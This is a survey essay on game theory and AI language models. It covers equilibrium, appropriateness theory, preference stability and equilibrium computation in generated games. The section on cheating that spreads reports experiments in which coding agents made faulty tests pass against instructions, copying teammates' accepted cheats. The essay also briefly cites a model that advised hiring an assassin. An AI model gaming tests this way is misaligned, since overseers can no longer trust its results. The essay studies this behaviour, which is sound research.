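The standard reply is that utilities represent choices, not feelings. A poker program does not mind losing chips, but it folds, calls and bluffs according to its payoffs, and an opponent who assumed it did not care about winning would lose money to it. Requiring the operator to post a bond gives the operator a reason to pick a careful agent, but the agent will act differently only if its program or prompt makes it do so.

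If payoffs represent choices, as the reply holds, the numbers in a prompt are a model's payoffs only when its choices follow them. A model that cooperates after reading that defection has a payoff of 5 may have made a mistake, or it may be playing a game with different payoffs from those in the prompt. The objection about stakes then becomes the question of whether a model's choices are consistent enough for it to have payoffs at all, which researchers can test. Hadfield and Koh see an advantage over experiments with people, because an experimenter can make an agent's stakes in the laboratory match those it would face in use.

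### Old models with new labels

Hadfield and Koh give three reasons against applying economists' existing models of human behaviour to AI agents unchanged. An economist might do this if payoffs need only represent choices. The approach has some appeal because language models are trained on economics textbooks, and where their behaviour departs from the textbook, it often shows human biases.

There is too little evidence about how AI agents behave, and findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Small differences between people and AI agents can also grow when many of them interact. In the coordination game, a player should choose B only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to choose it. If people put that chance at 66 per cent and AI agents at 68, two people will choose A and get 2 each, while two agents will choose B and get 1 each.

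Hadfield and Koh's third reason is that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising. They compare the problem to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then advised a user with marital problems to hire an assassin. An economist who had based the model's payoffs on its training task would not have predicted that advice.

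Hadfield and Koh also ask whether AI agents will require new equilibrium concepts. Besides readable code and erasable memory, they point to preferences that change during a game, perhaps because the agent changes them deliberately. In the earlier game of market entry, the newcomer enters because the established firm would rather share the market than fight. Suppose an agent runs the firm and visibly rewrites its own preferences so that it would rather fight. The newcomer then stays out, and the firm gets 2 instead of 1 by its original preferences. An owner could also choose such preferences for an agent from the start. But if two owners send agents to divide a sum, and each agent refuses less than 60 per cent, the agents will never agree. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a race to the bottom.

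A defender of equilibrium can treat the choice of an AI agent's preferences as the first move in a larger game, and Hadfield and Koh suggest modelling the owners' choice this way. Their warning is therefore mainly against specifying the model of an AI agent by analogy with people. It leaves open whether mutual best response, applied to the right game, would still predict what the agents do.

### What someone like me would do

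A more radical criticism drops payoffs altogether. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, starts from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen's idea that people decide what to do by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The paper models people as if they answered these questions using a language model in their head that predicts how a text would continue.

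In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and has an apple and a banana in front of her. The likely continuation of this text is that she eats the apple. If the text also includes her memory of her friend Bob asking her to save the apple for him, she is likely to eat the banana instead. Nobody has assigned a number to apples, bananas or Bob's friendship, and Alice doesn't have to work out what Bob thinks she will do. The researchers accept that such reasoning can help in unfamiliar situations where a lot depends on the choice.

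Two further ideas extend the theory to groups. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A sanction is anything people do or say that conveys approval or disapproval. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity to convention with a thought experiment. Suppose an agent remembers people doing one thing in a situation, and a share of those memories is replaced with memories of people doing another. The agent is sensitive to convention if the change makes it more likely to do the second thing, and if a larger share makes this more likely still.

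Equilibrium theorists have their own account of norms. Hargreaves Heap describes drivers at a crossroads who begin to give way to whoever is older. Once some drivers do this, others benefit from doing the same because it prevents crashes, and nobody has to believe that the old deserve priority. On this account, a sanction works by changing payoffs. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 3 for defecting makes cooperation the best response to either choice by the other player. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, a sanction is information that makes the punished action a less likely continuation, and it affects everyone who hears of it.

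Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour. They argue that a good enough predictor will maximise a score if that is the aim stated in the text. Weighing consequences is then one of many things people do in certain situations, and a prompt containing a payoff table may be one of those situations. They concede that theories based on reward can also be made to fit all the facts, but argue that theirs is simpler because nobody has to specify the rewards. Their theory also explains where tastes come from, such as why people tend to like the music they grew up with, whereas a theory that starts from preferences has to take those tastes as given.

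The theory may not be as simple as claimed. It needs no payoff table, but it relies on a network trained on a vast amount of text, whose predictions nobody can work out by hand. Leibo and colleagues answer that a theory based on reward would also need such a network to supply common sense. Still, a theory that can account for the behaviour of any maximiser rules out very little until someone specifies which precedents an agent has learned.

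### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did specify the precedents. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In some conditions, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

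When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agents saw | Percentage that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6 |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44 |
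| That statement and a teammate's accepted cheat | 96 |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34 |

In these experiments, a program accepted or rejected each submission based solely on the visible tests. Agents gained nothing by matching a teammate, so this was not a coordination game. If the agents were responding only to incentives, a teammate's work could matter only as information about what would be accepted or how to achieve it.

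Some of the results fit that account. The statement about acceptance increased cheating when there was no cheat to imitate. In another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised the rate of cheating from 0 to 14 per cent. Imitation alone does not explain either result, or why the label on a cheat mattered so much.

Other results are hard to explain by incentives. Agents who had read that passing code is accepted already knew that cheating would work, yet an accepted cheat in the record more than doubled their rate of cheating. The note about the audit should have made cheating less attractive, but 68 per cent of agents who had read it cheated, compared with 44 per cent of those who had read only the statement. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments. When Vaid changed only the label, most agents still copied a rejected cheat.

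Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat may also show agents how to cheat, since they could see code that passed where every honest attempt had failed. But when Vaid showed agents working alone a code snippet of a successful cheat, with no author given, the number who cheated rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when it attributed the same cheat to their own earlier attempt. Because the cheat was the same in both cases, the difference must come from who appeared to have written it.

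Precedent and approval together, as in the theory of appropriateness, account for this pattern better than imitation or incentives alone. But the theory did not predict the size of any of these effects, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not fit the pattern at all. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Leibo and colleagues could say that the model has a different idea of what an agent like itself does, and an economist could say that it has a stronger preference for following rules, but neither could have given that explanation before seeing the result.

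### Behaving as if

Defenders of equilibrium can answer these criticisms as supporters of level-k reasoning do, by claiming only that agents behave as if they reasoned the way the theory describes. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this defence in 1953. In his example, an expert billiards player makes shots as if solving the equations of motion, and the equations predict the shots even if the player doesn't know the equations.

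Leibo and colleagues rely on the same defence. Their 2024 paper models people as if they decided by answering questions, but does not claim that anyone recites the questions. Their disagreement with equilibrium theorists is therefore about which description is simpler and more useful, not about what happens inside a mind.

A theorist who defends equilibrium only as a way to predict behaviour cannot treat equilibrium play as evidence that an agent thought about its opponent. The theory also doesn't indicate where its predictions will fail. The equations of mechanics predict an expert billiards player's shots because long practice has corrected the player's mistakes, but they would predict a beginner's shots badly. Self-play gives a poker program similar practice. A language model that meets an unfamiliar game once has had none, so predicting its play correctly in one game is only weak evidence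 that the theory will do so in the next.

The defence is least helpful to someone who wants to change what agents do. Suppose incentives and precedent explained Vaid's results equally well. The remedy would be a heavier penalty for cheating if incentives were the cause, but if precedent were, it would be better to delete rejected cheats from the shared record so later agents never saw them. Vaid proposes this deletion as a future experiment. A developer who knows only that the agents behave as if they were maximising something has no basis for choosing between the two remedies.

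## Do AI models have preferences stable enough to define a game?

A payoff table describes an agent only if the agent's choices follow it. This is easy to arrange for a poker program, because its developers train it to win the same chips that a theorist would put in the table. With a language model, the payoffs in the prompt, the reward used in training and the preferences shown by its choices can all differ. For example, the developers may have rewarded the model for answers that people liked rather than for winning points. An equilibrium calculated from the model's own preferences might then describe it better than one calculated from the points, if those preferences stay the same from one prompt to the next.

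Researchers have to infer a model's preferences from its choices, because knowing the training reward does not reveal them. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out that a model first learns to predict text and that later training modifies the result in complicated ways, so the preferences that emerge are often opaque.

### When cooperation is not a mistake

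In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that values each of the other player's points at w times one of its own has the following payoffs.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3w > 5, which means w > 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5w > 1 + w, which means w > 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant when w is above 2/3, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium between two such players. When w is below 1/4, defection is still dominant. When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, like the two drivers at the narrow bridge.

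A weight above 2/3 can explain a cooperation rate of 100 per cent, whereas quantal response equilibrium, which treats such cooperation as error, cannot. The highly cooperative models that Pechon-Elkins and Chun studied might have had such a weight, but their game was repeated, and the prospect of later rounds could also explain the models' cooperation.

A dislike of inequality produces a different game. Suppose a player values an outcome at its own points minus k times the gap between the two players' points. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 5 − 5k, so cooperating is better if k is above 2/5. Against a defector, cooperating gives −5k and defecting gives 1, so defecting is always better. A player with k above 2/5 therefore does best by matching the other's choice. An experimenter who saw only a high rate of cooperation could not distinguish the two motives, but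 could do so by telling the model the other player's choice before it made its own. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) includes both motives in one utility function and estimates them together with the model's errors, which reduces the risk of counting a mistake as generosity.

With enough adjustable weights, a theorist can fit almost any choice, so the weights have to predict choices they weren't fitted to. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and gives the other player 3. A model that does this out of concern for the other player should also give up 2 points to give someone 3 outside a game. The calculation also shows how stable the weight must be to define a game. Cooperation stays dominant if the weight drifts between 0.7 and 0.9, but a drift between 0.5 and 0.8 changes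 which game the model is playing.

### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent.

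They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit some of the choices, and the researchers check them against the rest.

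The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as the expected-utility axioms require. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

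One of their results is evidence against stability over time. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later, and found that a hyperbolic discount curve fitted GPT-4o's choices well, while a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic discounting leads to preference reversals like those of Strotz's planner.

### When the model can decline to choose

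Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some over others. When they used a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries.

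The two findings are compatible. An indifferent agent that has to choose should split its answers evenly, and GPT-4o did not, so the forced choices reveal a tendency. But an agent that cared about the difference would not choose a neutral answer whenever one was available, unless it also cared about appearing impartial. A player in a game usually has to choose an action, so forced choices resemble games more closely. An agent with real tasks, however, can often decline or ask for instructions, and utilities from forced choices may then predict its behavior badly.

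Khan and colleagues found instability in other settings too. They gave five models survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. When models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them to give reasons first changed their ratings, and so did describing them as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Khan and colleagues accept that models may have stable preferences in narrow cases.

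Recent models are very consistent when the format stays fixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the remaining choices, and never less than 88.9 per cent. The paper nevertheless found a gap between these utilities and what the models did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes how Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work out of models by offering outcomes they preferred as incentives, with no reliable effect. This raises doubt about whether the models' preferences guide anything besides their answers to questions about preferences.

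### Risk and probability

An agent in a game also has to weigh payoffs by how likely they are. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. They varied the order of the options, presented the same gamble as a gain or a loss, and either stated the probabilities or showed a list of past results.

The models fell into two groups. Those trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much as a player maximising expected money would, and the leading models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that player's. Order and framing had little effect on their choices. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5, and order and framing both affected their choices. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend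 to depart from the theory.

Ge and colleagues then fitted a model with four parameters for attitudes to risk, the weighting of probabilities, and decisiveness about gains and losses. The table shows how closely the model's predictions correlated with choices they had not used to fit it.

| | Stated probabilities | Past results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
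| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.53 |

This is good evidence that the reasoning models choose consistently, though it rests on only three basic pairs of gambles. It may not show that the models have preferences of their own, because a choice between two gambles looks like an arithmetic problem, and a model trained on mathematics may solve it by maximising whatever quantity the prompt contains. In that case, the payoffs in the prompt would be the right ones to use in defining the game, but only when the prompt presents the decision as a calculation.

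Inferring payoffs from an agent's choices also requires knowing what the agent thought was likely. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes that the same choice can fit different payoffs if the probabilities differ. In the coordination game where matching on A gives each player a payoff of 2 and matching on B gives each a payoff of 1, suppose a model's stated probability that the other player will choose A is one-half, but the model chooses B. It may have a preference for B that the payoff table leaves out, or it may have acted as though the chance of A were below one-third.

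Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested, without assuming anything about models' payoffs, whether models act on the probabilities they state. They described patients to four models and asked separately for the probability of a disease and for a diagnosis. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them with it. If the stated probability reflected everything the model took into account, the diagnosed patient would be no more likely to have the disease than the other.

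In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decisions contained information about the disease that the stated probabilities lacked. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5 per cent on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, but by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. An analyst who relied on the stated probabilities would therefore make small errors about the payoffs of the stronger models and larger ones about Llama's. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models' actions vary as if guided by degrees of belief, but do not always match what the stated probability and the prompt's decision rule together imply.

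### The same payoffs in a different story

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran an early test of whether the story around a game can change a model's choices when the payoffs stay the same. They set four games in five situations, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times. For GPT-3.5, the story mattered more than the game. GPT-4 responded more to the game, but it always cooperated in the chat between friends, whichever game it was playing.

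Concern for the friend could explain this, but that concern might have to be very strong. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), a reanalysis of published results, uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 3 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 2. Cooperation is dominant only if a player values the other's points more than 5/3 as much as its own. GPT-4 may instead have had stable preferences and answered as though the friends would meet again, since its explanations stressed the long-term relationship even though the rules described a single encounter. A change in behaviour between stories therefore does not prove that preferences are unstable, because a story can change who the other player is and what happens afterwards.

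Changing the units is a cleaner test, because multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves every threshold calculated above unchanged. Yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that rescaling payoffs substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five cooperated more if the prompt described them as selfish than if it described them as cooperative. Diminishing returns to points might explain some effect of scale, but not why the selfish description produced more cooperation.

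*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found, by contrast, that cooperation in its prisoner's dilemma hardly changed when the prompt used different payoffs or replaced them with a ranking. In one version, each player received 3 or 7 extra points if the other cooperated. This should not affect a selfish player, but it makes cooperating more valuable to a player who cares about the other. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extra 7 points would lower the weight a player must put on the other's payoff for cooperation to be dominant from 2/3 to 1/5. The steady cooperation rates are therefore some evidence that the models did not cooperate out of concern for the other's payoff. The models did respond to wording, cooperating less when the prompt stated how different the other player was instead of giving the equivalent figure for how similar it was.

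Current models come closest to textbook game theory when they are given only the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that across 490 prisoner's dilemmas with no story, models chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91 per cent of the time on average. In realistic stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and a game like that of the two drivers, adding the numerical payoffs made equilibrium choices 7.7 percentage points more common. Models can also fail to react to a change that should matter. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed, but several models cooperated at a high rate in both cases.

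### What depends on the answer, and what would settle it

Bergemann and colleagues propose designing incentives so that an AI agent with unknown aims and abilities does best by being honest and following instructions. The proposal assumes that agents respond to payoffs. Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on it. If a harmless rewording of the prompt changes the preferences, incentives that work under one prompt may fail under another.

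An experimenter could test for stable preferences by estimating a model's payoffs in one setting and using them, unchanged, to predict its choices in another. They might measure w from simple divisions of points and then predict play in games with new numbers, stories, units and languages. The model would have preferences of its own that define a game if these predictions were more accurate than both the prediction that it maximises the points in the prompt and the prediction that it cooperates at a fixed rate. It would lack such preferences if the same division of points implied a w of 0.1 in one wording and 0.8 in an equivalent one, because defection would be dominant in the first case and cooperation in the second. A failed test would not by itself identify the cause. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains that the same inconsistent pattern of choices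 can mean either that an agent violates the independence axiom or that it cannot compare some of its options.

The results so far fit a third outcome better than either of these. Reasoning models often take their payoffs from the prompt when it presents a decision as a calculation, and become harder to predict when it presents the decision as a story. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly treats consistency tests as diagnostics of a particular trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function. On this reading, a theorist can write down a game for a given model and prompt, but has to check the payoffs again when either changes.

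## Do AI models compute equilibrium play or recall it?

Even a model that uses the payoffs in the prompt may not compute the equilibrium from them. Textbooks, lecture notes and online discussions give the solutions to the prisoner's dilemma, rock-paper-scissors and other famous games, and developers train language models on such texts, so a model that answers correctly in one of these games may be recalling the solution.

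Models can sometimes recognize a game even when its name is removed. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave models a game whose actions were labeled only with letters. Two of the 20 replies that Foster read from Gemini 3.8 Flash named the game's source, a 2001 paper by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. A game with no published solution is a better test. Researchers can create one by changing the payoffs of a familiar game or by generating a new game.

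### Payoff tables without names

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, on randomly generated zero-sum games. The prompt contained only a payoff table, and the model had to write a mixed strategy for each player.

Nie and colleagues scored each pair of strategies by its exploitability, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. A pair passed if its exploitability was less than a fifth of the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs in the table. In the earlier game with Top and Bottom, payoffs run from −2 to 3, so a pair would need an exploitability below 1 to pass. If both players flipped fair coins, exploitability would be exactly 1, so that pair would fail, as would every pair of pure strategies. The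 model answered four times for each game, and they counted the game as solved if the best answer passed.

By this standard, the model solved 34 per cent of 2×2 games, 18 per cent of 3×3 games and 2 per cent of 5×5 games, although it answered textbook games perfectly. The table compares it with versions that Nie and colleagues trained further and with a simple rule that picks, for each player, the single action with the best guaranteed payoff.

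| Percentage of games solved | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, best of four | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Best guaranteed action | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Trained on solutions, best of four | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Trained on solutions, first answer | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
| Trained on scores, best of four | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |

The simple rule does well on small games partly because about two-thirds of random 2×2 games have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. This makes the original model's score of 34 per cent even weaker than it first appears. Counting the best of four answers also overstates a model's ability, because picking the best answer requires knowing how to check for an equilibrium. The original model solved no 5×5 games when only its first answers were counted.

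Nie and colleagues conclude that the original model recalled the solutions to famous games and could not compute new ones. This fits their finding that adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered its score on 2×2 games from 34 to 10 per cent. But the famous games are also easier than random ones, since many have an equilibrium in pure strategies or one with equal probabilities. The model also had to answer in a fixed format without showing any working. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored close to zero, but it followed the format in only 8 per cent of its answers, so its score is little evidence of how well it can reason.

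The training results are stronger evidence that a small model can learn to compute equilibrium play. Nie and colleagues trained the model only on 2×2 and 3×3 games. One method trained it to copy solutions from a linear program, while the other rewarded it for lower exploitability without showing it any solutions. Both methods carried over to larger games, although the second was unreliable, with three training runs solving 58, 40 and 14 per cent of 5×5 games. The trained models' scores also hardly changed when the researchers reordered the rows and columns or rescaled the payoffs.

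The success rate of the model trained on solutions fell to about 1 per cent at about 12 actions per player. Prompt length alone does not explain the drop, because the success rate was still 83 per cent when the researchers added irrelevant text to 3×3 games to make the prompts as long as those for 12×12 games. They also extended 3×3 games to 12×12 by adding actions that no rational player would use, and the model solved 95 per cent of these. When the added actions had random payoffs, it solved 6 per cent.

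The model could therefore find a small game inside a large table but could not solve one in which many actions mattered. Training on larger games improved its strategies for 7×7 games, but it then produced no answers in a readable format for 12×12 games. Training it to write out its working made 93 per cent of those answers readable, but the model still solved only 4 per cent of the 12×12 games.

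### Familiar games with new payoffs

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the payoffs of famous games and kept the names of the actions. Models from 2024 and 2025 played 16 rounds against other instances of themselves. In the study's standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 4 each and mutual defection 2 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 1. The altered version swaps the 4 and the 6, so mutual cooperation pays 6 each and a lone defector gets 4. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Cooperating is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is more than one-third likely to cooperate.

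Two players who always cooperate each earn 64 points in the original game and 96 in the altered one, while two who always defect each earn 32 in either game. The table shows average points per player with the basic prompt.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 84.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 32.0 | 68.0 |
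| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama have the highest scores, but they cooperated in every round of both games, so they may not have detected the change in payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking gives better evidence of computation, because it always defected in the original game and often cooperated once the payoffs favoured it. DeepSeek-R1 mostly kept defecting. That may be a response carried over from the prisoner's dilemma, though a player who expects defection has good reason to defect in either game.

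Georgousis and colleagues also report that stronger models hardly changed their play when the prisoner's dilemma had new action names but the same payoffs. The published scores cannot support this, because they show several models averaging 96 points against their own copies, and two players in that game cannot both average more than 64. Mutual cooperation earns 96 in the version with altered payoffs, so the scores may come from that version instead.

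In rock-paper-scissors, the researchers tripled the points at stake when paper beats rock. The familiar advice to play each action a third of the time is now a mistake, since an opponent who always plays paper would win 2/3 of a point per round on average. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The opponent's average payoffs are

- s − 3p from rock
- 3r − s from paper
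- p − r from scissors.

All three expected payoffs are zero when r = p = 1/5 and s = 3/5. In equilibrium, players therefore choose scissors most often, the one action not involved in the tripled result, because frequent scissors deter the opponent from playing paper.

Many of the models played each action about a third of the time, as they would if they were recalling the standard solution. But Georgousis and colleagues treated a shift towards the actions with higher rewards as a sign of adaptation, whereas the equilibrium requires playing rock and paper less often. The scores between copies of the same model also reveal little, because two identical strategies average zero in this game however bad they are.

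### Card games that a program invents

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on more complicated games. Its program generates two-player, zero-sum betting games with hidden cards. It randomly chooses the deck, the number of private cards, the order of betting, and whether the game includes auctions, simultaneous moves or chances to see an opponent's card. The program then assembles a rulebook from text written for each component. It rejects some games, such as those in which one seat wins more than 65 per cent of decided deals when both players choose at random. The researchers kept 2,000 of 12,351 games and picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

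In one of these games, each player starts with ten chips, puts three into the pot and gets three cards from a deck of eight. Between two rounds of betting, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of losing a chip for doing so. If either player later holds a pair, both choose simultaneously whether to press, hold or bluff. The final score is the sum of the card ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. General knowledge of poker may help a model play such a game, but the model is very unlikely to have seen the game's solution.

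Nine models played in April and May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September. Two models played each deal twice, swapping seats so that both faced the same conditions. They had no memory of earlier deals and were not told who their opponent was. Shadarevian and colleagues used more than 40,000 matches to estimate each model's strength in chips per game, relative to the average of the twelve.

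| Model | Strength |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 |

The order of the top four models is uncertain. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large on the eight hardest games as on all 50. The gap grew most when the best action depended on what would happen later in the deal.

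Several results count against recall as the explanation for the leading models' success. Shadarevian and colleagues predicted the models' strengths on ten newly generated games before anyone played them, and the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual one. The original ranking also had a correlation of 0.83 with results from ten card games without betting, and 0.95 with combined results from six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Games close to poker should reproduce the ranking best if the leading models were relying on memories of poker, but they found no such pattern after allowing for complexity.

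They also had three models write complete strategies for 20 of the games and tested how well other models responded. Telling the responding models their opponent's strategy raised their winnings by an average of 0.72 chips per game. On five games that the researchers could solve, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within sampling error of the best possible response when they knew the strategy. Without knowing it, they scored 0.81 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. These opponents were new, so the models could not have memorised how to beat them.

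### Why breaking even is not equilibrium play

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games, 26 of them exactly, and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy from both seats. The five frontier models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a chip. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

The researchers then scored 66,306 decisions from the tournament by calculating how many chips each action gave up compared with the best action, assuming that both players followed the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra gave up nothing in 99.1 per cent of its decisions. When the researchers divided the games into thirds by difficulty, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98.6 per cent in each third, while most other frontier models fell to between 87 and 95 per cent in the hardest. But the figures for the hardest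 third come from only two of its 16 games, as most were too large to solve.

A player can achieve such scores without playing an equilibrium strategy. Against an opponent who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally, someone who always plays rock wins, loses and draws a third of the time each, so they break even. By the same measure, none of their choices lowers their expected score. But they lose every round to an opponent who always plays paper.

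The same problem arises in betting games. In the earlier bluffing game, a second player who folds to every bet does as well against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy as one who mixes correctly. But an opponent who noticed the constant folding could bet on every hand and win 1 chip per hand instead of 1/3.

Playing against the equilibrium can therefore reveal bad actions, but it cannot reveal that a player uses good actions in the wrong proportions.

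One small game from the tournament has only a jack, a queen and a king, and the rules publicly reveal who holds the queen. In equilibrium, the other player bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, which makes the queen's holder indifferent between calling and folding. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both derived this in their written reasoning, which suggests they computed it, since they are unlikely to have memorized such a fraction for a new game. But Llama 3.3 70B always called with the queen, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama. GPT-6 Astra scored −0.95 chips in this game despite ranking first overall. Against an equilibrium opponent, bluffing with the jack does no worse on average than not bluffing, so the decision scores would not have counted these bluffs as mistakes.

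To test directly whether models randomise, Shadarevian and colleagues gave them the same prompt ten times at decisions where equilibrium play requires randomising. The strongest models nearly always chose the action with the higher equilibrium probability. GPT-6 Astra gave more than one answer at only 9 per cent of these decisions.

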